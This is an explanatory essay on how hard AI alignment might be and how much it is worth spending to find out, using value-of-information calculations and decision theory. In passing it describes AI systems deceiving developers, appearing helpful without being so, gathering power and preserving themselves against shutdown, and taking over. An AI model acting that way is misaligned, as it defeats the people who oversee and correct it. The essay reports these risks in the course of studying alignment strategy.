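# The value of learning how hard AI alignment is

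## What it means not to know how hard alignment is

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how hard this will be for systems far more capable than people. Some researchers expect that something close to ordinary engineering will be enough, others expect decades of work, and a few doubt that it is possible. The best use of money and talent depends on who is right, so finding out has some value, but it is much less clear whether that value justifies taking effort away from alignment itself.

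Developers make modern AI by training a large network, not by writing out its behaviour as rules. They adjust the network step by step so that its outputs score better with human raters or automatic checks. This training favours whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. For example, a model can learn to look helpful instead of being helpful. People often notice such problems in today's systems. In 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

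Noticing a problem gets harder as the systems improve. Anthropic's strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little chance of spotting a grandmaster's. There is also reason to expect a capable system with the wrong goals to be dangerous and not merely useless. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources, and impossible to reach once someone has switched the system off. A system that plans well therefore has some reason to gather power and preserve itself, whatever its final goal. Researchers call this argument instrumental convergence. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he thinks the basic story is right.

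The worst outcome on this account is an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a series of lectures in which Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main training methods and joined OpenAI's board in 2026, described what this would look like. AI systems with goals would run the world as humans do now, and even a president who wanted to stop them would fare no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

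People who want to lower this risk mostly work on technical research, governance or pause advocacy. Technical research looks for methods that make AI safe. Some researchers, for instance, try to induce misalignment in real models in toy settings, to learn how easily it arises and which remedies work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that these are called "model organisms", like the fruit flies biologists study. Governance means rules, standards and oversight, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute's pre-release testing of advanced models. Pause advocates campaign for a halt or a slowdown. One of them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt. Its *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably end in human extinction,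 and calls on governments to act aggressively to prevent it.

### Ways of expressing difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how much work, time and restraint it takes to build advanced AI that is safe. It is a fact about the problem and does not depend on how careful or reckless the people facing it are. Defining it precisely enough that someone could learn its value is harder than giving this rough description, and the available attempts do not all measure the same thing.

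In its 2023 statement, Anthropic divided the possible difficulty of alignment, from very easy to impossible, into three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic scenarios, the techniques of that time are already largely sufficient. Those techniques were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the sort they rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating using a written list of principles. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. These are the easy, intermediate and hard difficulty worlds, and nobody knows which one we are in.

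The scheme's coarseness is useful because each world calls for a clearly different plan. But the scheme has no obvious place for a problem that would take forty years to solve. Such a problem is intermediate because it is solvable, yet for anyone who expects very powerful AI within five years, it might as well be insoluble. (Anthropic did allow for a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world halts AI progress while research continues.) Another flaw is that Anthropic described the optimistic scenarios partly by their outcome, as worlds with very little chance of catastrophe from safety failures, which assumes that developers will use the techniques that work.

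Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) is a finer version. It grew out of a thread by Chris Olah of Anthropic, who had compared alignment with feats ranging from building a steam engine to settling P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. Martin replaced the feats with techniques and defined the level of difficulty by the least advanced technique that would align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

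| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, so long as nobody gives the system plainly bad goals |
| 2 | RLHF, done diligently |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, with AI ratings covering cases that human ratings miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people supervise work they could not check alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, improved by research that AI systems carry out |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal processes |
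| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

Two thresholds on the scale matter more than the individual steps. Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of good goals, because a system that understands its situation may have learned to produce whatever a human judge wants to see. Above level 7, the system's abilities grow so suddenly that earlier alignment methods stop working, which Martin, following the MIRI researcher Nate Soares, calls a sharp left turn.

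The scale only ranks levels of difficulty, so level 8 is not twice as hard as level 4, and Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. It makes sense to give a probability that the difficulty is no higher than level 5, but an average difficulty of 5.5 would be meaningless. Even the ranking is tentative, since interpretability might turn out to be easier to develop than scalable oversight, which the scale places at a lower level.

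It is also unclear what counts as success. Martin defines difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to guide an AI system's behaviour well enough to mitigate the risks, and "well enough" can be read in at least two ways. It could mean that a technique must keep working however intelligent the system becomes, or only that it must work on systems strong enough to reduce the remaining danger, for example by doing alignment research themselves. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, takes the second reading in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He writes that aligning superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, but that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Two people could therefore agree about superintelligence and still disagree about how hard alignment is, because they have different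 tasks in mind.

Neither scheme has units. The "alignment tax" does. In general it is the extra cost of making AI aligned compared with making it unaligned, as EA Forum's *alignment tax* puts it, and one can count the cost in money, performance or time. Counted in time, it becomes a ratio:

alignment tax = (years to build aligned AGI if nobody builds it until they are more than 95% confident it is safe) ÷ (years to build AGI as things now go)

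AGI here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If the world is on course to build AGI in four years but would need six to build it safely, the alignment tax is 6/4, or 1.5. Someone who thinks alignment is trivial would put the tax close to 1, someone who thinks it is a real but tractable problem might say 1.1 to 1.5, and a pessimist would say 2 or more, with no clear upper limit. Such numbers make disagreements much easier to see. They are also relevant to policy, because Christiano distinguishes paying the tax, by persuading or coordinating developers to accept it, from reducing it with better methods.

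However, the ratio doesn't show how long the delay would be. A tax of 1.5 means one extra year if AGI is two years off and ten extra years if it is twenty years off, and those are very different things to ask of a company or a government. The ratio can also change even if alignment is exactly as hard as before. Suppose safe development still takes six years, but developers cut the time they need for unsafe development from four years to two. The tax then doubles from 1.5 to 3.

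The tax also depends on how likely success has to be. An earlier proposal, Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared a project that took every possible shortcut with one careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The question was whether the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer. A threshold of 95% could give a very different tax for the same problem, partly because it also counts the time people need to become confident. If alignment were easy but proving it took a decade, the tax would be high, and it is not obvious that "hard" is the right word for that case.

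### Difficulty and catastrophe

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, draws the line that the other measures blur. He calls the technical facts the problem profile. It includes such things as which kinds of training lead a model to scheme against its developers, and how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping a model's reasoning readable. Nature sets these, and people can only discover them. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles that a civilisation would survive, in the sense of not losing control of its AI. The overall chance of avoiding failure combines the two:

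P(no failure) = Σ P(d) × P(no failure | d)

The sum runs over every possible problem profile d. People change their estimate of the first factor, P(d), when they learn how hard alignment is. The second factor depends on how people respond.

Carlsmith divides competence into three "security factors": safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely; risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is; and capability restraint, the ability to hold back when safety requires it. He illustrates them with an expedition into a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and the option of standing still until the way is clear (capability restraint). Finding out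 how hard alignment is would improve the flashlight, which helps little if the explorers would walk on regardless of what they saw.

The difficulty of alignment does not by itself determine whether there is a catastrophe. Suppose alignment is easy, and making a powerful system safe takes four extra months of well-understood work. There could still be a catastrophe if the leading developer is six weeks ahead of a rival, skips the work, and loses control of the system. Now suppose alignment is very hard and would take thirty years, but tests reveal this in time and governments agree to stop. The result would be what Carlsmith calls a costly non-failure: people avoid catastrophe and keep control, but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence.

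For this reason, a forecast of doom doesn't reliably show how hard the forecaster thinks alignment is. When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked Christiano about the risk of a takeover within a year, Christiano said it was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers continued without precautions that slowed them down. The problem is equally hard in both cases, and only the developers' restraint differs.

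Carlsmith's split has limitations. He grants that problem profiles vary in many ways at once and that a single spectrum of hardness is a simplification. For example, a strategy built around interpretability might work well on one hard profile and badly on another. The problem is also not entirely fixed by nature, because developers choose what kind of AI to build, and a different choice might present them with a different problem. The split is still the one to use, because without it people can easily mistake evidence of reckless behavior for evidence that alignment is hard.

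### How far apart informed people are

Opinions on how hard alignment is still vary widely, despite several years of work on increasingly capable models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses fears of misalignment as unscientific and regards safety as an engineering problem that developers solve by finding root causes, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全承諾成挑戰 產業巨頭對風險認知現分歧* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an article in *The Atlantic*. Leike thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable", while his Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thinks it could very well demand an effort like the Apollo programme. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, written up in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI said that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving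 signalled strong disagreement.

Researchers disagree even about how aligned current models are. Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned, while Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes the opposite view.

Meanwhile, people have to decide how to spend their budgets. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, note that substantial money and effort already go to both approaches and that the choice between them is not obvious. Knowing how hard alignment is would make the choice clearer. Anthropic said in 2023 that gathering information about this was one of its top priorities. But the experiments, forecasts and theory that might provide it take researchers, computing power and time that could otherwise go to technical research, governance or pause advocacy. How much of a limited budget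 should go to learning how hard alignment is?

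## How the value of information is calculated

The value of a piece of information is how much better someone can expect a decision to be if they learn it first. For example, a funder can allocate a budget now, or learn something about how hard alignment is and then allocate it. The difference between the expected results of the two options is the most the funder should give up to get that information.

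The method comes from business statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), used utilities and personal probabilities to work out what a sample is worth to the person who pays for it. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant who knew the lowest rival bid. The clairvoyant is still a standard teaching device. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307* course, for example, describes one as an expert whose forecasts are always correct.

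### The formulas

Call the possible uses of the budget a and the possible difficulty worlds d. P(d) is the probability the funder gives to world d, and U(a, d) is the payoff from use a if d is the actual world. Σ means "add up", and "max over a" means "take the best of the available uses". A funder who chooses without learning anything can expect:

V(no information) = max over a of [Σ over d of P(d) × U(a, d)]

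The funder averages each use over all the worlds, then picks the use with the highest average. With perfect information, the order changes. The funder first learns the world and picks the best use for it. Before the news arrives nobody knows which world it will be, so the average comes last:

V(perfect information) = Σ over d of P(d) × [max over a of U(a, d)]

Subtracting V(no information) gives the expected value of perfect information.

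Real evidence is imperfect. Suppose a test has several possible results r, and P(r | d) is the probability of result r if the world is d. The overall probability of the result is P(r) = Σ over d of P(d) × P(r | d). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each world once the result is in:

P(d | r) = P(d) × P(r | d) ÷ P(r)

The funder picks the best use under these revised probabilities, and averages over the results that might come up:

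V(test) = Σ over r of P(r) × [max over a of Σ over d of P(d | r) × U(a, d)]

The test is worth V(test) minus V(no information). The funder then subtracts the test's cost to decide whether to run it. Lecturers at Linköping University stress that this subtraction only works if value and cost are in the same unit, which is awkward when the value is a lower risk of catastrophe and the cost is money. The example below avoids this problem by measuring the cost as a share of the budget.

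If the same use is best after every possible result, V(test) equals V(no information) and the test is worth nothing to this decision, no matter how surprising the results are or how much they change anyone's beliefs. Someone who would fund technical research however hard alignment is gains nothing, as a funder, from learning how hard it is. The same finding might be worth a lot to someone with a different choice to make.

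### The three-world example

Suppose a funder puts its whole budget into technical research, governance or pause advocacy. The payoff of each option is the number of percentage points by which the budget reduces catastrophe risk, net of costs. Nobody has measured such payoffs, and all the numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Use of the budget | Easy (0.3) | Intermediate (0.5) | Hard (0.2) | Expected payoff |
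|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Governance | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Pause advocacy | −2 | 4 | 8 | 3.0 |

The expected payoff of research is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.5, and the other two expected payoffs are calculated the same way. Research is the best choice for a funder who learns nothing more.

A funder who knew which world they were in would choose governance in the easy world (2 points), research in the intermediate one (10) and pause advocacy in the hard one (8), for an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2 points. Perfect information is therefore worth 7.2 − 5.5 = 1.7 points. The hard world contributes most of this, 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 points, because the funder would gain 7 points there by switching from research to pause advocacy. The easy world adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The intermediate world adds nothing, even though it is the most likely and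 has the most at stake, because the funder would have chosen research anyway.

If finding out uses up a share c of the budget, and payoffs shrink in proportion to what is left, the funder breaks even when 7.2 × (1 − c) = 5.5, so c is about 24%. This is a ceiling, since a funder who spent the full 24% would be no better off than without the information. The ceiling is higher if the last part of the budget does less good than the first, because giving it up then loses less. If payoffs grow with the square root of spending, for example, the ceiling is about 42%.

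No one can sell the funder perfect information, so take a test that flags 70% of hard worlds and 10% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 7, because a flag is seven times as probable in a hard world as in any other. A flag comes up with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. If it does, the probability of a hard world rises from 0.2 to 0.14 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.64. The rest of the working is the same arithmetic for each world and each use (rounded, so the probabilities do not quite add to 1):

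| | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this result | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Easy | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Intermediate | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Hard | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Payoff of technical research | 3.05 | 6.19 |
| Payoff of governance | 4.18 | 4.46 |
| Payoff of pause advocacy | 5.73 | 2.23 |

If the test raises a flag, the funder switches to pause advocacy. Otherwise, the funder stays with research. The expected payoff is 0.22 × 5.73 + 0.78 × 6.19 = 6.09, compared with 5.5 without the test, so the test is worth 0.59 points. The funder could spend at most 1 − 5.5 ÷ 6.09, or about 10%, of the budget on the test before it stopped being worthwhile.

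The test is worth only about a third as much as perfect information, although it is quite a good test, and the reason is false alarms. There is a 14% chance that the world is hard and the test flags it, which gains the funder 7 points. But there is also a 5% chance of a flag in an intermediate world, where switching away from research loses 6 points, and a 3% chance of one in an easy world, where it loses 3. If t is the share of hard worlds that the test flags and f is the share of other worlds, then as long as a flag is strong enough to change the decision:

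value of the test = 1.4 × t − 3.9 × f

The 1.4 is 0.2 × 7, and the 3.9 is 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 6. Catching ten more of every hundred hard worlds would raise the value by 0.14 points, while eliminating false alarms would raise it by 0.39. With these payoffs, a researcher improving the test should probably work on the false alarms first.

### What drives the result

Suppose the funder gives a hard world a probability other than 0.2, and splits the rest between easy and intermediate worlds in the same ratio as before (3 to 5). The payoffs and the test stay the same.

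| Probability of a hard world | Best use without information | Value of perfect information | Ceiling on spending | Value of the test | Ceiling on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Research (6.34) | 0.71 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | Research (5.50) | 1.70 | 24% | 0.59 | 10% |
| 0.4 | Research (4.38) | 3.03 | 41% | 1.67 | 28% |
| 0.8 | Pause advocacy (6.75) | 1.05 | 13% | 0 | 0% |

The best use changes from research to pause advocacy when the probability of a hard world rises above about 0.41. Near that point, the three uses have almost the same expected payoff but very different payoffs in each world, so a funder there has the most to gain from learning. The test is worth more than a quarter of the budget to the funder who starts at 0.4. It is worth nothing to a funder who starts at 0.05, because a flag would only raise the probability to about 0.27 and research would still be the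 best use, or to one who starts at 0.8, who would choose pause advocacy even if the test raised no flag. People who disagree about how hard alignment is should therefore expect to disagree about whether to pay for evidence on it, even if they agree about how good the evidence is.

The value of information also depends on the payoffs. Suppose pause advocacy would remove only 4 points of risk in a hard world instead of 8, perhaps because governments would mostly ignore it. At the original probabilities, research remains the best choice without information, but perfect information is now worth 0.9 points instead of 1.7. The test is worth 0.25 points instead of 0.59, and a flag now makes governance the best choice. Information is worth less because the best response to bad news is less effective, even though alignment is as uncertain as before.

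### Why free information should not hurt

In every case so far, the value of information was zero or more. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. He cited earlier work by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Dennis Lindley that came close to this result. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms adds a 1954 version by Leonard Savage and two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

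The proof is short. For a use a and a result r, let g(a, r) be the part of a's expected payoff that comes from the cases where the test gives result r:

g(a, r) = Σ over d of P(d) × P(r | d) × U(a, d)

In every world the probabilities of the results add up to 1, so adding g(a, r) over all the results gives the ordinary expected payoff of a. Let a* be the best use without information. Once a result r is in, the funder can still choose a*, so the best use at that point is at least as good:

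max over a of g(a, r) ≥ g(a*, r), for every r

Adding this up over all the results gives:

Σ over r of [max over a of g(a, r)] ≥ Σ over r of g(a*, r) = max over a of [Σ over r of g(a, r)]

The left side is V(test) and the right side is V(no information), which proves the theorem. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) describes the inequality as the "average of maximums" being at least as high as the "maximum average". The inequality is strict if there is some chance of a result that makes another use better than a*.

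The theorem is about expected value, so information can still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. In the three-world example, the test has an 8% chance of doing this. The funder should still want the test, just as a patient should want a good medical test that is sometimes wrong.

The proof has four premises that matter here. The first is that there is a single decision maker, with one set of probabilities and one set of payoffs. If several competing parties can respond to the news, one of them may be better off if nobody hears it. The second is that the decision maker updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best option, and expects to do both. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who is about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He has good reason to avoid the experiment.

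The decision maker must also be free to act afterwards, with the same options as before, which fails when the information comes too late. The inquiry itself must not affect the outcome. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need it, Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, and Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier to check. A subtler case is a reader who learns the murderer's name before starting a detective novel. Bradley and Steele point out that this knowledge is not free in Good's sense, since it makes the book worth less. Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is "clearly false" without such premises.

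The theorem also assumes something about how people value acts. Good used Savage's decision theory, in which the probabilities of the worlds do not depend on the act. Some philosophers prefer evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news is that one has chosen it. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem fails under this theory. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. You may look inside before you choose. Once you have looked, you will take both boxes whatever you saw, because doing so gets you an extra $1,000. But taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so an evidential decision theorist would refuse to look, even for free. Skyrms finds that the theorem still holds for causal decision theory, which values an act by its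 effects.

### Choosers who would rather not know

Two other exceptions arise from doubts about exact probabilities and from a dislike of risk. They are harder to set aside because they involve a single person who has a real decision to make and whose attitudes seem sensible.

Many people would hesitate to put the chance of a hard world at 0.2 and might prefer to say that it is between 0.05 and 0.5. Philosophers represent this state of mind with a set of probability assignments, and call the probabilities imprecise. In 2008 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that someone with imprecise probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, also describe situations in which such a person does better to ignore relevant information.

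Bradley and Steele use two urns, X and Y, to explain the problem. Each urn holds ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn, then draw a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. At this stage the chance of black is exactly one half, because any surplus of black in one urn is matched by a shortage in the other. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so you should take it.

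Now suppose you can first learn, for free, which urn the coin picked. If you learn that it was X, the chance of black becomes the share of black marbles in X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same holds for Y. Either way, the bet's expected value, which was exactly 1, could now be anywhere from −1 to 3. This widening is called dilation. A cautious chooser who judges each option by its worst expected value will then turn the bet down and get 0. Knowing this in advance, the chooser would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

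Bradley and Steele reply that the problem is the cautious rule, not the evidence. They recommend a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every probability assignment in the set. They picture the set as a committee whose members each hold one precise assignment. By Good's theorem, each member would want the evidence if they alone were making the later choice. Because the whole committee will make that choice, no member can be sure that learning will turn out well, but no member can be sure that it will turn out worse than not learning. So the permissive rule always allows people to take free evidence.

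This is a weaker guarantee than Good's. Under the permissive rule, a person can still rationally pay to stay ignorant, which many people will find hard to accept. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better.

The exception for risk-averse choosers comes from Lara Buchak, who defends a theory in which people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Her *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that it can be rational not to look for more evidence when the gains do not make up for the risk that the evidence misleads. In her theory, a chooser values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Expected value weights each improvement by the chance itself, while a risk-averse chooser might use the square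 of the chance, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%.

Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, works through a case with two lotteries:

| | State 1 (chance 1/6) | State 2 (chance 1/3) | State 3 (chance 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With squared chances, A is worth 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)² = 0.28 and B is worth −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.14, so the chooser prefers A. A free experiment would show whether state 3 is the actual one. If it is, both lotteries pay 0. If it isn't, the chances of states 1 and 2 become 1/3 and 2/3, B is worth 1.22 against 1.11 for A, and the chooser would switch to B. Running the experiment therefore amounts to choosing B, which the chooser currently values less than A, so the chooser refuses the experiment even though it is free.

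In 1988, Peter Wakker identified the general cause of such refusals of free evidence, which is a violation of expected utility theory's independence axiom. The chooser here violates it by preferring B to A when state 3 is ruled out, but A to B when there is also a half chance of getting 0 from both. Some philosophers reject theories that allow people to refuse free evidence. Buchak disagrees, and maintains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that such choosers are rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) conclude that if this sort of risk-avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

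Ye replies that evidence gives people more plans to choose from. Someone who hasn't seen a weather forecast can plan to take an umbrella or leave it at home. With a forecast, they can also plan to take it only if the forecast is rain, or only if it is dry. Adding plans can't make the best available plan worse if the chooser keeps the same standard of what is best. The risk-averse chooser in the example doesn't, because B looks better after the experiment than it did before. Ye concludes that having more evidence is always at least as good as having less for a "resolute" chooser, who settles on the best plan beforehand and then follows it. A resolute chooser could run the experiment and take A regardless of the result.

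Philosophers disagree about whether rational people have to be resolute. For an organisation, the question is also practical. A funder could write down in advance what it will do after each result, but the people who run it next year might not feel bound by the document.

Despite this exception, most risk-averse choosers still want most evidence. When the chances in the three-world example are squared, governance becomes the best choice without information, at 3.48 against 3.25 for research, because its worst outcome is better. If the funder runs the test and then follows its risk-averse preferences, it will choose pause advocacy after a flag and research otherwise. Before the test is run, that plan is worth 3.85, so the funder would still want the test and would gain 0.37 points from it.

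Ye also discusses a failure that has nothing to do with attitudes to risk and arises when people can't tell exactly what their evidence is. Imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4 and all equally likely. From a distance you can only narrow the hand down to its true position and the two on either side. If it points at 2, you can tell that it points at 1, 2 or 3. Two of those three are odd, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is odd, although it is even. At every other position you also become two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. Suppose you can bet on odd or even, risking 0.6 to win 0.4. You would decline both bets without looking, but after looking you would take one and always lose.

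You go wrong by trusting the evidence without considering which hand positions would have produced it. Someone who knew how the glance worked and could recognise which set of three they had seen could work out the hand's exact position. This failure seems more relevant to alignment than the urns or the lotteries, because a test that reliably misleads its users without their noticing would be worse than no test.

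### When a little information is worth nothing

By Good's theorem, information has a value of zero or more. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a very small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information has any value, its marginal value must therefore rise before it can fall, whereas with most things that people buy, each further unit adds less value than the one before.

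*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions. A number θ measures how informative a test is, with θ = 0 when each result has the same probability in every world. Radner and Stiglitz assumed that there are finitely many worlds and results and that, as θ rises from zero, the probability of each result changes smoothly and the chooser's best act changes continuously from the single act that is best with no information.

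The result holds because at θ = 0 the chooser does the same thing whatever the test shows. A slight increase in θ makes some test results a little more likely in a given world and others a little less likely, and these changes add up to zero because the probabilities of all the test results always add up to 1. Since the chooser still does practically the same thing after every test result, the changes in probability have practically no effect on how well the chooser does.

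*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives an even simpler explanation for cases with a limited number of options. Each option is best over some range of beliefs, so if someone's beliefs are well inside one of these ranges, information that shifts those beliefs only slightly is worth nothing to them.

The three-world example is a case of this kind. Suppose the false alarm rate stays at 10% while the share of hard worlds that the test flags varies. If that share is also 10%, the test is useless because a flag is equally likely in every world. Above 10%, the test is informative, but it is worth nothing until the share reaches about 28%, when a flag becomes strong enough evidence to make the funder switch. Each further ten percentage points adds 0.14 points of value. A funder who could move money between uses in small steps would get some value from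 weaker evidence, but probably not much. Under Radner and Stiglitz's conditions, halving the strength of an already weak signal typically cuts its value to about a quarter.

Chade and Schlee conclude that people will not buy small quantities of information. As the price falls, their demand will jump from nothing to a substantial amount, and some of them will tend to specialise in producing information.

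The result can fail, however, if the chooser is exactly undecided between two options, because even a faint signal is then enough to settle the choice. It can also fail if a signal is rare but decisive. A test that flags only 2% of hard worlds and never gives a false alarm will almost certainly show nothing, yet it is worth 1.4 × 0.02 = 0.028 points. It would be worth half of that if it flagged 1%, because its value rises from the start in proportion to the share of hard worlds it flags. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007), by Michel De Lara and Laurent Gilotte, gives a condition on the information alone that guarantees zero marginal value for the first small amount of information, whatever the chooser's preferences.

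Whitmeyer argues that the marginal value of information depends heavily on how one measures an amount of information and on who picks it. Suppose the amount is how far the results are expected to move the chooser's beliefs, on a suitable measure of distance. If the chooser can pick the most useful information of a given amount, the first small amount has a positive marginal value, and that value never rises as the amount grows. If an adversary picks the least useful information, the first small amount is almost always worthless. Research on alignment difficulty presumably falls between these extremes, since researchers can choose what to study but can't run a decisive experiment at will.

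When tests are weak, a funder also has to consider how many to buy. Suppose a test flags 50% of hard worlds and 20% of the others. A flag raises the probability of a hard world from 0.2 to 0.38, just short of the 0.41 at which the funder would switch, so one such test is worth nothing. Two independent tests like this are worth 0.19 points together, because two flags would change the decision, and three tests are worth 0.29 points. A funder who judged each proposed test separately, as most grant committees do, would turn down all three.

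## Which decisions the answer would change

In the three-world example, information was valuable because the budget was best spent on governance in the easy world, technical research in the intermediate one and pause advocacy in the hard one. The value of information in practice therefore depends on whether real plans differ between worlds as sharply as the invented payoffs do, and whether the people behind those plans could change course.

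### What each world favours

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic set out a plan for each level of alignment difficulty. If alignment is easy, the company expects its own choices to matter much less, because catastrophic safety failures are unlikely whatever it does. Its alignment research would mainly speed up useful applications and reduce everyday harms. It might also turn to helping policymakers with structural risks, since the main remaining dangers would include misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Easy alignment therefore favours work on governance. Halting AI development would delay its benefits without preventing a catastrophe.

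How much governance an easy world needs depends on what makes it easy. People who say that AI will be aligned "by default" can mean three quite different things, and two further positions deny it:

| Position | What it claims | What policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | Intelligence brings good behaviour with it, so a misaligned superintelligence may be impossible | Almost no work on alignment; attention to misuse and economic disruption |
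| Semi-weak alignment by default | Misalignment is possible, but companies want to sell safe products, and that is enough to keep dangerous ones off the market | Light rules on transparency, or none |
| Weak alignment by default | Market pressure is enough once ordinary staff concern, social norms and existing regulation are added | Moderate rules that build on existing ones; protection for whistleblowers |
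| Tractable alignment | Things go wrong by default, but a special and achievable effort can prevent it | Large research budgets, liability reform, active regulation, coordination between developers and governments |
| Intractable alignment | Catastrophe is likely unless the world sharply restricts AI development | Treaties, monitoring of computing power, a halt |

This spectrum measures more than difficulty, because the semi-weak and weak positions depend on how companies, customers and regulators behave, which is part of what Carlsmith calls the competence profile. Experiments on AI models could not distinguish these two positions, but evidence about markets might, such as evidence on whether customers notice unsafe behaviour soon enough to punish it. They probably would if the harm were quick and visible, but probably not if it were delayed or spread thinly over many people.

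If alignment is of intermediate difficulty, technical research does the most good, because a solution exists but nobody has found it yet. Anthropic's plan for this case is to identify the dangers of advanced systems, find safe ways to train them and spread those methods. The company separates "medium-easy" cases, where steadily improving techniques like Constitutional AI would help a lot, from "medium-hard" ones, where interpretability seems to be its most promising approach. Governance has a supporting role, since a safe method only helps if developers use it.

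If alignment is hard, research cannot deliver a safe system in time, and the only option left is to stop people from building an unsafe one. Anthropic says its role would then be to gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can act. Technical work would still be useful because pause advocates and governments would need that evidence.

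It would be hard to hold Anthropic to this promise, because the plan does not specify which findings would be enough. The company warned that the signs of a hard world may be sudden and hard to spot, and that such a world might look easy until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should act as though it may be in a hard world until it has enough evidence that it isn't.

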